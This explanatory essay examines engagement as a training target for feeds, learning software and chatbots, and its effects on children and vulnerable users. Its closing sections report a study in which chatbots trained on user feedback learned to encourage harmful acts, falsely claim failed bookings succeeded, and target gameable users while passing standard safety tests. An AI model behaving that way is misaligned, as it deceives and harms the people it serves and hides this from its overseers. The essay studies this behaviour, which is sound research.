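# Engagement as a training target for systems that serve children, struggling learners and other vulnerable users

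## What engagement is, how systems are trained on it, and who counts as vulnerable

Engagement is what a firm can observe people doing with its system, such as clicking, spending time, sending messages and returning. Social media companies, learning software makers and chatbot developers all record it. Many also use it as a training target, meaning the quantity they train or tune a system to increase. The practice is best documented for recommender systems, the software that picks and orders the items each user sees on services such as YouTube, TikTok and Facebook.

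Engagement differs from welfare, which is how well a person's life or learning is going. A firm that trains a system on engagement in the hope of serving its users is using it as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. Much of the dispute over these systems is about how closely engagement tracks welfare, and it is sharpest when the users are children, students who have fallen behind, or people in distress.

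### What the systems record

A group of researchers and platform employees held a one-day workshop on how feeds rank content. Their report, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), defines engagement narrowly as an action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, reposting, or spending time looking or watching. It defines retention separately, as the choice to return to the platform. The wider sense of engagement covers both, since firms pursue both and often pursue narrow engagement to increase retention.

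Some of the recorded actions express displeasure. In the public description of its main feed, X (2026), formerly Twitter, lists fifteen actions that its model predicts for each post. They include liking, replying and following the author, but also muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

A learning program logs exercises started and finished, right and wrong answers, hints requested, minutes per week, and days of use in a row. Right answers relate directly to learning, while minutes and consecutive days do so only if the student is working at something useful. A chatbot logs the number of messages, the length of the conversation, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, requests for a second answer, and whether the person returns the next day. It also logs the text of the conversation, where a lonely or suicidal user may say so, whereas a feed's log would show only a pattern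 of viewing.

### The training loop

The procedure is similar in all three settings. The firm logs users' behaviour, and engineers train a model on the log to predict how a given user will respond to a given output. The live system then assembles candidate outputs, scores them with the model and delivers those that score high. Before adopting a change, the firm usually runs an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of the product, and keeps the version with the better results. Logging continues, but the new log records reactions only to outputs the system showed, so each round of training partly depends on what the system selected in the previous one.

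In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains how feeds predict a user's response to a post. The software first cuts the pool of possible posts to a few hundred, then estimates the user's response to each from how similar users responded to similar posts. Past behaviour counts for far more than stated age or location, mainly because there is so much of it. Narayanan roughly estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Even with this much data, the predictions are weak for any one person, though they are useful in aggregate. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

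A learning program's output may be the next exercise or a reminder on the student's phone. A chatbot's output is its reply, which developers commonly score with a reward model, a model they train for that purpose.

It is easy to misread the claim that a firm "maximizes engagement", because the target can enter at several levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four:

| Level | What the firm looks at | Typical period |
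|---|---|---|
| Ranking function | Predicted probability that this user clicks on this item | Each request |
| Launch decision | Change in clicks, views or quality in an A/B test | 1–2 weeks |
| Team goal | Difference from a group of users who did not get the new features | 6–12 months |
| Company goal | Daily users, revenue, prevalence of rule-breaking content | Ongoing |

A company could therefore remove all click data from its ranking function and still select for engagement by launching only changes that raise daily use. This matters for learning software and chatbots, where the training target may look harmless and the pressure toward engagement may come from decisions about which changes to launch.

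### The ranking rule

Most large feeds combine their predictions in the same simple way. For a given user and item,

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

where each P is the predicted probability that this user takes that action on this item, and each w is a weight that the firm assigns to the action. The feed then shows items roughly in order of score. Some terms can be expected quantities in place of probabilities: a leaked TikTok formula, which Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, reproduce, adds expected playing time to the probabilities of a like, a comment and a play.

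Take two videos and one viewer, with invented numbers. One video is a guitar lesson, the other a quarrel between two celebrities.

| Action | Probability, lesson | Probability, quarrel | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 0.04 | 5 | 5 |
| Comment | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1 | 10 |
| Watch to the end | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |

Under the old weights, the lesson scores 0.50 + 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.81 and the quarrel scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.35 = 0.61, so the lesson comes first. Raising the weight on comments from 1 to 10 raises the lesson's score to 0.90 and the quarrel's to 1.15, so the quarrel comes first. The two tie when the weight is exactly 5. The firm has changed only this weight, while the viewer's tastes and the predictions have stayed the same. Neither score includes a term for whether the viewer is better off afterwards.

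Milli and colleagues recount that when Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of an ordinary like, and that internal evidence later linked the weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation and toxic content. They also report that employees at firms choose such weights using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement.

X published its working weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press account of the release, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take the action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X's engineers added a note to the code to correct readers who had concluded that one report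 cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to affect the score.

The weights also change over time. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the code releases, gives −55.72 for "not interested" and 0.708 for a like at the latest change. Since August, the "not interested" penalty has grown in absolute terms but shrunk relative to a like, from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79.

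The 2026 weights also count how long users pause over a post, which they hardly choose to do. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that it seemed to leave this out. He welcomed the omission because people pause over trashy material that they would never share. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the 2026 code, puts the weight at 0.004 per predicted second, so about two minutes of expected viewing add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

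### Why firms use engagement

The engineering reason for training on engagement is that it provides plentiful data almost immediately. A platform may want advertising revenue, satisfied users and perhaps some civic good, but as Narayanan points out in his longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, nobody has a good way to trace those outcomes back to showing one person a particular post at a particular moment. Engagement can be tied directly to each item, because users either react to it or don't within seconds.

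Companies also have a financial reason to optimize for engagement. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that they tune feeds for session length, interaction and return visits because these represent the attention they sell to advertisers. This tuning does increase use. In experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook and Instagram moved some users to roughly chronological feeds in 2020, and over three months their time on the service fell by 20% and 10% respectively. The comparison group had the full production feed, which also includes quality filters and other features, so engagement prediction may not explain the whole difference. Learning software and chatbots rely more on renewals and subscriptions for revenue, but a school or a subscriber has little reason to keep paying for a product that nobody opens.

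Welfare is harder to measure than engagement. A feed's logs do not record a child's sleep, and a student's grasp of fractions may not show until an exam months later. Firms survey users, but the answers are sparse and the effects small. An internal Facebook document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues describes measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

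The same difficulty arises in judging whether a system has improved. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, a 2020 paper on a ranking method tried on Twitter, does not report engagement figures as proof of success, because if engagement and value are different, a rise in engagement cannot establish a rise in value. The paper instead looks for ways to check whether a measurement captures what it is meant to. Few firms can be this strict about engagement figures, which they receive continuously and for free.

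### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is someone whose age, condition or situation makes harm from a system more likely or more severe. There are two views on where this vulnerability comes from.

Legislators have mostly identified vulnerable people by fixed groups: children, older adults, and people with a disability or a mental illness. Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues, in *Vulnerable by Design*, find this approach in the UK's Online Safety Act and in the drafts of the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act, though they see some recognition in the draft AI Act that a person can also be vulnerable in relation to a system. Fixed groups are practical because a statute can name them and a firm can at least try to check a user's age.

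Nyhan and colleagues object that lists like these locate the problem in the person rather than in the system's design. They borrow from the legal theorist Martha Fineman the idea that vulnerability is part of the human condition, not a trait of certain groups, and they argue that a recommender system can make a user vulnerable who wasn't before. Their clearest example is dieting videos. Most viewers can watch one without harm, but a long run of them may harm a person with an eating disorder, who does not explicitly count as vulnerable under the policies the researchers reviewed.

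They claim more than their evidence supports. They describe health problems among young YouTube users as a direct result of the platform's recommendations, but the study they cite found only an association between poor body image and time spent on social comparison online. Girls who already dislike their appearance may compare themselves with others more. Other work does support the general view that vulnerability can change. Schokkenbroek and colleagues (2026) surveyed social media users and found five profiles of dependency, from functional use to very high dependency with many motives. They conclude that dependency changes with people's circumstances and the technology around them. In legal scholarship, Tseng goes further in *Making Vulnerability*, arguing that platforms impose vulnerability by limiting their users' choices.

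If everyone counts as vulnerable, the term may not help a regulator with limited staff decide where to start. But the harm in the dieting example depends on both the disorder and the repeated exposure, so it seems best to treat vulnerability as a product of a person's condition and what the system exposes them to. On this view, a nine-year-old is vulnerable to most systems, and a competent adult may become so for some months after a bereavement. A pupil who is two years behind in mathematics belongs to no protected category, but software that keeps up her daily streak with exercises she can already do may serve her poorly.

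The views also point to different remedies. Someone who thinks in fixed groups will ask for age checks and special settings, while someone who blames the design will want to change the training target for all users, including those no check would identify. A firm rarely knows who has an eating disorder, for example, but its model may still respond to the disorder. Narayanan notes that recommendation models can pick up age, gender and race from viewing patterns without anyone having asked for them, and there is no obvious reason why a health condition should be different.

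### Trials, cohort studies and effect sizes

Researchers have two main ways to study whether engagement harms or helps such users. One is a randomized trial, in which they assign people by chance to different conditions, such as a ranked or a chronological feed, and then compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the condition. An A/B test is a randomized trial that a firm runs on its own product.

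In a cohort study, researchers follow a group of people over time and record how much each of them uses a system and what happens to them, without assigning anyone to use it more or less. Such a study can run for years and cover exposures that would be unethical to impose on a child. But heavy users differ from light users in other ways, and unhappiness may lead to heavy use as well as follow from it. Trials also have weaknesses. Most are short, and having a teenager leave a platform for a month while all her friends stay on it doesn't show what her life would be like if the platform didn't exist. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) recommends combining the two methods, as epidemiologists and climate scientists do.

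To compare results across different tests and questionnaires, researchers often express them as an effect size in standard deviations (SD), where the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average:

effect size = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

On a test with a standard deviation of 100 points, a gain of 20 points is 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. An effect of 0.05 SD would lift the same student to the 52nd.

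Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to feed ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A trial needs roughly 6,300 questionnaire respondents in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 SD reliably, which partly explains why firms so seldom detect one. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the null results don't prove that platforms have no effect on well-being, since an experiment that changes some users' ranking for a few months leaves the rest of the platform as it was.

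A forty-minute session in a log may be a child practising long division, or the same child still on a feed at one in the morning when she had meant to close it. A system trained to increase time spent will work to lengthen both sessions. For which users and tasks does more engagement mean more benefit?

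## When more engagement helps the user and when it does not

### The case for trusting what people do

One answer is that more engagement always means more benefit, since people would not keep using something that did them no good. This rests on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that a person's choices show what she wants. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, relied on it in February 2026 when he testified in a Los Angeles trial over harm to a young user of Instagram and YouTube. The Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that he called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable and said he assumes people do more of a thing when it is useful to them. He also said that Meta had dropped its teams' goals for time spent in favour of "utility and value", but the plaintiff's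 lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors internal milestones in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026.

There is a reasonable case for following users' choices. A firm that overrides them needs some other idea of what is good for its users, and that idea may be mistaken or self-serving. A user's behaviour is also often better evidence of her tastes than a guess based on her age. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarizes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that personalized rankings left people substantially better off than a single bestseller ranking for everyone, though the gains were uneven. They measured consumer surplus, which is roughly what a purchase is worth to the buyer beyond its price. Economists usually infer that worth from people's choices, so such a result can show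 that personalization helps people get what they choose, but not that their choices are good for them.

Lanier replied in court that people also do more of what they are addicted to. Zuckerberg conceded that this "can be true" but didn't think it applied to Instagram. In March the jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded the plaintiff $6 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The verdict concerned two companies' products and one woman's injuries, so it doesn't settle whether heavy use generally reflects value. Answering that question requires some explanation of how people come to use something more than they want to.

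### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it without worrying.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the platform aims to make users as well off as possible but sees only what users do, so it takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users. They make this assumption to show that engagement can mislead even a firm with no interest in selling advertisements.

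Each user combines a deliberate self, which looks ahead and weighs alternatives, with an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. The user meets a stream of items, and four quantities describe what happens:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item to the deliberate self, while it still has something to gain |
| W | What the time an item takes would be worth elsewhere |
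| q | Chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still has something to gain (the content's "span") |
| p | Chance that an item grips the impulsive self, so that the user moves to the next one without deciding to (its "moreishness") |

A session has two phases. While the deliberate self still has something to gain, each item brings a net benefit of v − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to her, but she can leave only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. She therefore watches another p/(1 − p) items on average and loses W on each. Adding the phases together gives

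session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Moreishness (p) makes a session longer but reduces its benefit to the user. If p is zero and the value of each item stays the same, a longer session can only mean that the content interested the user's deliberate self for longer, so the revealed-preference reading is correct.

The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that it can estimate how a typical visit will go, including the part it won't control, and that it stays away when the expected net benefit is negative.

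### Two ways to reach 29 videos

Suppose that a platform offers a user ten videos worth 1 each, and that the time each video takes is worth 0.5 to her elsewhere. The ten good videos bring her a net benefit of 5. After them she keeps watching worthless videos, with probability p of going on each time. The platform then tries two changes, one that makes the videos harder to stop watching and one that doubles the supply of good ones. On average:

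| Version | Good videos | Worthless videos | Total watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, p = 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 |
| More moreish, p = 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 5 − 9.5 = −4.5 |
| More good videos, p = 0.9 | 20 | 9 | 29 | 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 |

Both changes raise viewing from 19 videos to 29. An engineer who reads the A/B test would launch either with equal confidence, though one reduces the user's benefit by 5 units and the other increases it by 5.

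Measuring session length in more detail wouldn't help. In the paper's version of the model, the ten and twenty good videos are averages that correspond to q = 0.9 and q = 0.95. The two altered versions differ only in that the values of p and q are swapped. Because the formula for session length is symmetric in p and q, both versions have the same distribution of session lengths.

Collecting more behavioural data of the same kind does not solve the problem either. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue that algorithms trained on behaviour fail to reflect preferences whenever psychological biases affect the user's decisions. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that high-volume behavioural signals disproportionately record fast, emotional responses. If so, the error is systematic, and a larger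 dataset will reproduce it more precisely. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, propose that algorithms should infer the state of mind behind an action as well as predict the action.

A user with good foresight would never use the version that leaves her 4.5 worse off. As p rises from zero to 10/11, or about 0.91, her sessions lengthen from 10 videos to 20 and her net benefit falls from 5 to zero. Beyond that point she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general result that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. As moreishness increases, engagement climbs steadily until the user quits "cold turkey". The paper connects this with people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, and who are often among the heaviest users.

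The loss of 4.5 therefore falls on someone who keeps coming back because she doesn't foresee how the visit will go. This weakens the common reassurance that a firm would lose the users it harmed. In the model, the users who leave are the ones who can protect themselves, so the firm doesn't learn from departures that it is harming the others. A user who always expects to stop after ten videos will return every evening, and her visits will count in the product's favour.

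### Which features of the content change

A platform has no separate controls for value, span and moreishness. It can change the topic, length or format of what it shows, and each change may affect several of these quantities at once. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can reach its "content manifold". Whether raising engagement helps the user depends on the shape of this set and where in it the platform starts.

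Gripping content is often more enjoyable too. Suppose there are still ten good videos, but each is now worth 1 + 0.5p, so that more gripping videos are also somewhat better. At p = 0, the user watches 10 videos and has a net benefit of 5. Her net benefit peaks at about 7.3 when p is roughly 0.68 and she watches about 12 videos. It then falls to zero when p is about 0.95 and she watches 29 or 30. A platform that removed everything gripping would leave her worse off than necessary. A platform that followed the engagement figures would go well past her best point, because those figures would keep rising as her net benefit fell.

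Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, the engaging content must be more moreish, have a longer span with less value per item, or both. The second case doesn't require an impulsive self. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. In the numbers used above, with p at zero, ten videos worth 1 each bring a total net benefit of 5, while twenty padded ones worth 0.6 each bring 2. The user isn't hooked and regrets nothing in particular, but the padded series takes twice as much of her time for less than half the net benefit. A pupil who has to finish a long unit to learn a short idea is in the same position.

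The interface matters as well as the content. Autoplay raises p because it removes the pause in which the deliberate self might have decided to leave. A longer list of suggestions is more likely to include something good, but also something that draws in the impulsive self. In the model, the number of suggestions that maximizes engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user. The reverse can also happen, because a user who fears being drawn in becomes choosier about staying.

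How much an item makes people want more of it also depends partly on the user. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) separates how tempting an item is from how much it enriches the person who consumes it, and lets both vary from one user to another. The same videos could therefore enrich one person and mainly tempt another.

### When creators respond to the target

So far we have assumed that the platform chooses from a fixed stock of content, but the people who make videos and posts learn what the ranking rewards and produce more of it. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game among creators who compete for a recommendation. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and how much into tricks such as sensational headlines, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort.

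In their simplest version, a user's net benefit from a post is

benefit = quality − (tricks ÷ tolerance) + baseline

where tolerance is how little the tricks bother her, and the baseline is what she gets from a post on which the creator spent no effort, compared with doing something else. She consumes the post only if the benefit is zero or more. The platform recommends the post with the highest engagement score, quality plus tricks, among those that she would accept.

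Consider an example with two creators, a tolerance of 1, a baseline of 1 and tricks that take no effort. If the platform recommends posts at random, neither creator gains from any effort, so both produce plain posts and the user gets 1 from whichever she sees. If the platform ranks by engagement, each creator adds tricks until the user is only just willing to look, and he can add more only if he improves the quality enough to keep her. At equilibrium, where neither creator can do better by changing his approach, the post she sees has an average quality of about 0.67, compared with zero under random recommendation. However, her net benefit is always zero, because the tricks cancel out both the added quality and the baseline of 1.

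The theorem generalizes this. Engagement ranking is strictly worse for users than random recommendation if:

- all users have the same tolerance for tricks;
- tricks are a cheaper way than quality to raise engagement;
- a post made without effort is already worth more to users than their alternative.

If an effortless post is worth no more than the alternative, both methods give users a net benefit of zero. So the result matters most where people would have been glad to see ordinary posts, such as news from friends, and matters less where most unranked material is junk.

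Engagement ranking can do better than random when users differ, as it does in some cases that Immorlica and colleagues construct with two kinds of user whose tolerances are fairly close. Judging by the benefit formula, the probable reason is that a post barely acceptable to the less tolerant user is more than acceptable to the more tolerant one. When the tolerances are far apart, creators tend to make posts for only one group, and Immorlica and colleagues find cases in which engagement ranking again does worse than random.

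They also show that quality and tricks tend to rise together, because users put up with tricks only in posts that are otherwise good. They tested this with survey data on the Twitter feeds of 1,730 people, using readers' ratings of how angry an author seemed as a proxy for tricks and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. This correlation is poor evidence for the claim, because a like is itself a form of engagement and the same figure would appear if angry posts attracted more likes regardless of quality.

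Immorlica and colleagues also find that when tricks take more effort, the average quality of what users consume falls, because creators spend effort on tricks that they could have spent on quality. They take this as a reason for platforms to publish their ranking formulas, which should make tricks easier. But quality isn't the same as benefit. If tricks in the example above take half as much effort as quality, the average quality that the user sees drops from about 0.67 to 0.14, while her net benefit rises from zero to about 0.08 because she also sees fewer tricks. Making tricks easier would therefore leave her worse off.

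All this assumes a user who can judge a post before consuming it and who refuses any that would leave her worse off, so her net benefit can fall to zero but no lower. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real users can't always judge so well. If a user is easily fooled by headlines, her net benefit can fall below zero.

### Whose judgement counts

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones and the impulsive self as an obstacle to them, which simplifies the psychology. *Before You Scroll Again*, a review of research on self-control by Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), favours the view that a person makes a single valuation at each moment, weighing reward, effort and what else she could be doing, over the view that two systems compete. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they use the two selves as a convenient way to represent inconsistent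 choices and don't depend on the psychological theory. Their argument does assume that people spend more time than they meant to and mind it afterwards.

Ahmed and colleagues found evidence of both. They followed 21 people aged 18 to 33 for a week and asked about regret after 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. Controlling for the gap halved the coefficient on length, from 0.36 to 0.18. Users did not especially regret long sessions they had planned, which fits the distinction between the model's two phases. But the sample was small and included no children, and participants reported both the gap and the regret in the same short survey, so those in a regretful mood may have been more likely to say they had stayed too long.

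There is also a philosophical objection to correcting people's choices for error. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this implicitly assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose preferences the economist tries to recover. It is not obvious that anyone has such an agent. Someone who planned to watch a friend's holiday videos for ten minutes and watched for an hour may have discovered that she wanted the hour. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends correcting preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On that view, a user's wish to sleep can conflict with her decision to keep scrolling even if she has no inner agent who is always right.

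That seems enough to make the model work for an ordinary adult who says that she wants to stop and can't, but not for every vulnerable user. A person with an eating disorder may plan an evening of dieting videos, watch exactly as many as she intended and regret none of them. Under the model, she would have no conflict and a high net benefit. Her deliberate choices are part of the problem, so a more sophisticated measure of engagement, or asking her whether she was satisfied, would lead to the same mistake.

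For a child the assumption fails in more ordinary ways. A nine-year-old may not know how a visit to a feed usually ends, so she can't protect herself by deciding to stay away, as the user in the model does. She may also undervalue the alternatives. The quantity W includes sleep and the reading practice she would rather avoid, and she won't notice the effects of missing either for some time. Her considered preferences are also still forming, partly under the influence of what she watches. Even when a child has a settled wish to skip fractions, adults don't ordinarily conclude that skipping them is good for her.

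Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that Lanier produced a 2020 Meta document at the Los Angeles trial in which 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. On a revealed-preference reading, Facebook was especially valuable to 11-year-olds. Under the model, they may instead have been especially bad at foreseeing or resisting the urge to return. The retention figure is consistent with either reading, and also with the possibility that children who join early differ from other children.

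Users can in principle correct an engagement-driven system by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user who chooses deliberately whether to open an item but stays on it for as long as impulse dictates. Suppose a tempting video would hold her for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. The algorithm recommends whatever yields the most expected time, so to shift it she must open the tempting kind less than 40% of the time, giving up a little immediate enjoyment with each refusal. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The algorithm steers the rest toward its own objective. A small deliberate signal, such as an extra click to register disinterest, greatly reduces the foresight required, but the user still needs some, and a young child or a person in crisis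 may have very little.

### When engagement is a good proxy

Kleinberg and colleagues give one set of conditions in mathematical form. If none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, then maximizing engagement costs the user little. Let a be the highest moreishness of any available content, let every item's average value lie within b of some typical value v₀, and let N be the length of the session that would be best for the user. Then

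benefit lost by maximizing engagement ≤ 2b × N + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.1, b = 0.05, v₀ = 1 and a best session of ten items, the user loses at most about 1.1 from a net benefit of around 5. With a = 0.9, the limit rises to more than 10, which is too high for the guarantee to be useful. The loss from unequal value also grows with session length, so small differences in quality matter more in a product that people use for hours.

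These conditions concern the content, and they are sufficient for the user in the model, who knows her own interests. For real users, the argument requires further conditions. They must have a fair idea of how a session will go, be free to leave it, and put a reasonable value on what they would otherwise be doing. What they are trying to get from the system must be good for them. Where other people supply the content, it must be hard for those people to win attention by means that users would rather do without.

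A competent adult who looks up guitar lessons on a service without autoplay probably meets most of these conditions. A pupil whose teacher has set twenty minutes of practice at the right level may meet them too, since the teacher has already judged what the time is worth and when it should end. But if the software can choose between hard and easy exercises, the exercises are no longer equally valuable, and it can raise the number completed by choosing easy ones. A lonely teenager on an endless feed at night meets hardly any of the conditions.

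A firm can test some of this on its own product. In the model, the benefit of a session eventually rises with its length if the content's span exceeds its moreishness, and eventually falls if moreishness exceeds span. The firm can therefore ask users about their sessions and check whether longer ones are more satisfying. It can also insert a pause into the stream. Users who still have something to gain will continue after the pause, while those kept there only by impulse will often leave, so a large drop in viewing suggests that much of the engagement was worthless to users. Longer sessions among fewer users suggest the same. If the tests indicate that engagement is a poor guide to benefit, the firm has reason to look for something else to rank by, though most recommender systems use predicted engagement, according to *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024).

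Each of these tests still relies on the user to recognize a bad session and then say so, leave at the pause or not come back. A young child, or a person whose illness affects what she looks for, may not recognize one, so the firm would need evidence from outside the session, such as a parent's account of the child's sleep, a clinician's assessment or a test of what the user has learned.

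## How a target averaged over all users treats a vulnerable minority

Evidence about one child's sleep or one patient's condition rarely reaches the people who decide which version of a product to launch. They look at averages over all users, and an average can rise while a few users come to harm.

### The arithmetic of a 2% minority

In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are gameable, meaning that harmful replies can lead them to give positive feedback. Feedback runs from 0 to 1. An honest reply earns 0.60 from every user. A reply that endorses whatever harmful thing the user wants to do earns 0.90 from the 20 gameable users and 0.20 from the other 980, who recognize the advice as bad.

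| Policy | Feedback from the 20 | Feedback from the 980 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest replies to everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Harmful validation for everyone | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.214 |
| Harmful validation for the 20 only | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.606 |

A firm that tried harmful validation on everyone would drop the idea when its ratings collapsed. If the chatbot uses it only on the 20, the average rises from 0.600 to 0.606, and an A/B test would show a 1% gain. With one yes-or-no rating per user, reliably detecting a gain that small would take roughly 105,000 users in each group, a number a large service can easily reach.

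The chatbot doesn't have to be certain who the 20 are. If a user has probability p of being gameable, harmful validation scores 0.90p + 0.20(1 − p) on average, which is more than 0.60 once p exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. Training on feedback therefore rewards validating anyone who seems more likely than that to be gameable, including some people who are not. A smaller minority reduces the total gain but doesn't change this threshold.

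Breaking the ratings down by type of user would not help either. The 20 users' ratings have risen from 0.60 to 0.90, so a firm that examined this group separately would conclude that they were its most satisfied customers.

### Training on simulated thumbs

This arithmetic shows that targeting would increase the reward, but not that training would produce it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate that it can, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by a second language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model to produce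 more replies like the best and fewer like the worst, then repeated the process with the updated model.

They built four settings, and at first all the simulated users gave gameable feedback:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user wants to give in to drinking, theft, violence or another destructive habit | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
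| Booking-assistance | A booking tool fails, which the user cannot see | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action-advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political-questions | The user asks about a political issue and lets her own view show | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

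The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The original model had behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some that involved action advice. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medicine from her pharmacy and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training.

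Williams and colleagues then mixed gameable users, who reward bad advice, with ordinary ones in the therapy chatbot setting, because it is unrealistic to assume that every user is gameable. Each user came with a short profile, like the notes a chatbot with a memory might keep. The gameable users' profiles suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, while the others' suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still advising the rest appropriately. The effect showed little sign of fading as the gameable share fell.

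The way the researchers chose training examples probably increased gameable users' influence on the model. If 2% of users are gameable, a batch of 160 conversations would include about three with them. But only the ten best-rated conversations in the batch count as positive examples, so a single highly rated conversation with a gameable user could make up a tenth of those examples.

Because a profile that describes someone as gullible makes targeting easy, Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, this time with half the users gameable. When they removed the profile but left the vulnerability fairly clear from the message, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster. If the messages contained few clues, it had difficulty telling the groups apart in a single exchange but managed in two. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations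 with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. In one version, the groups differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target users who liked red.

A list of recognized vulnerabilities would never have included a liking for red. The 20% also matter, because those users received bad advice that they would not have rewarded. If 2% of users were gameable, the model would need much stronger evidence about each person before harmful advice raised its expected reward, so it would probably make this mistake less often.

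### Why the safeguards missed it

Williams and colleagues ran one standard test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. The tests use general prompts, such as a quiz question with the user's own guess attached, a poem to comment on or a sentence to finish. Nothing in these prompts would lead that model to treat the user as gameable.

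Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have overestimated how much safer the users were.

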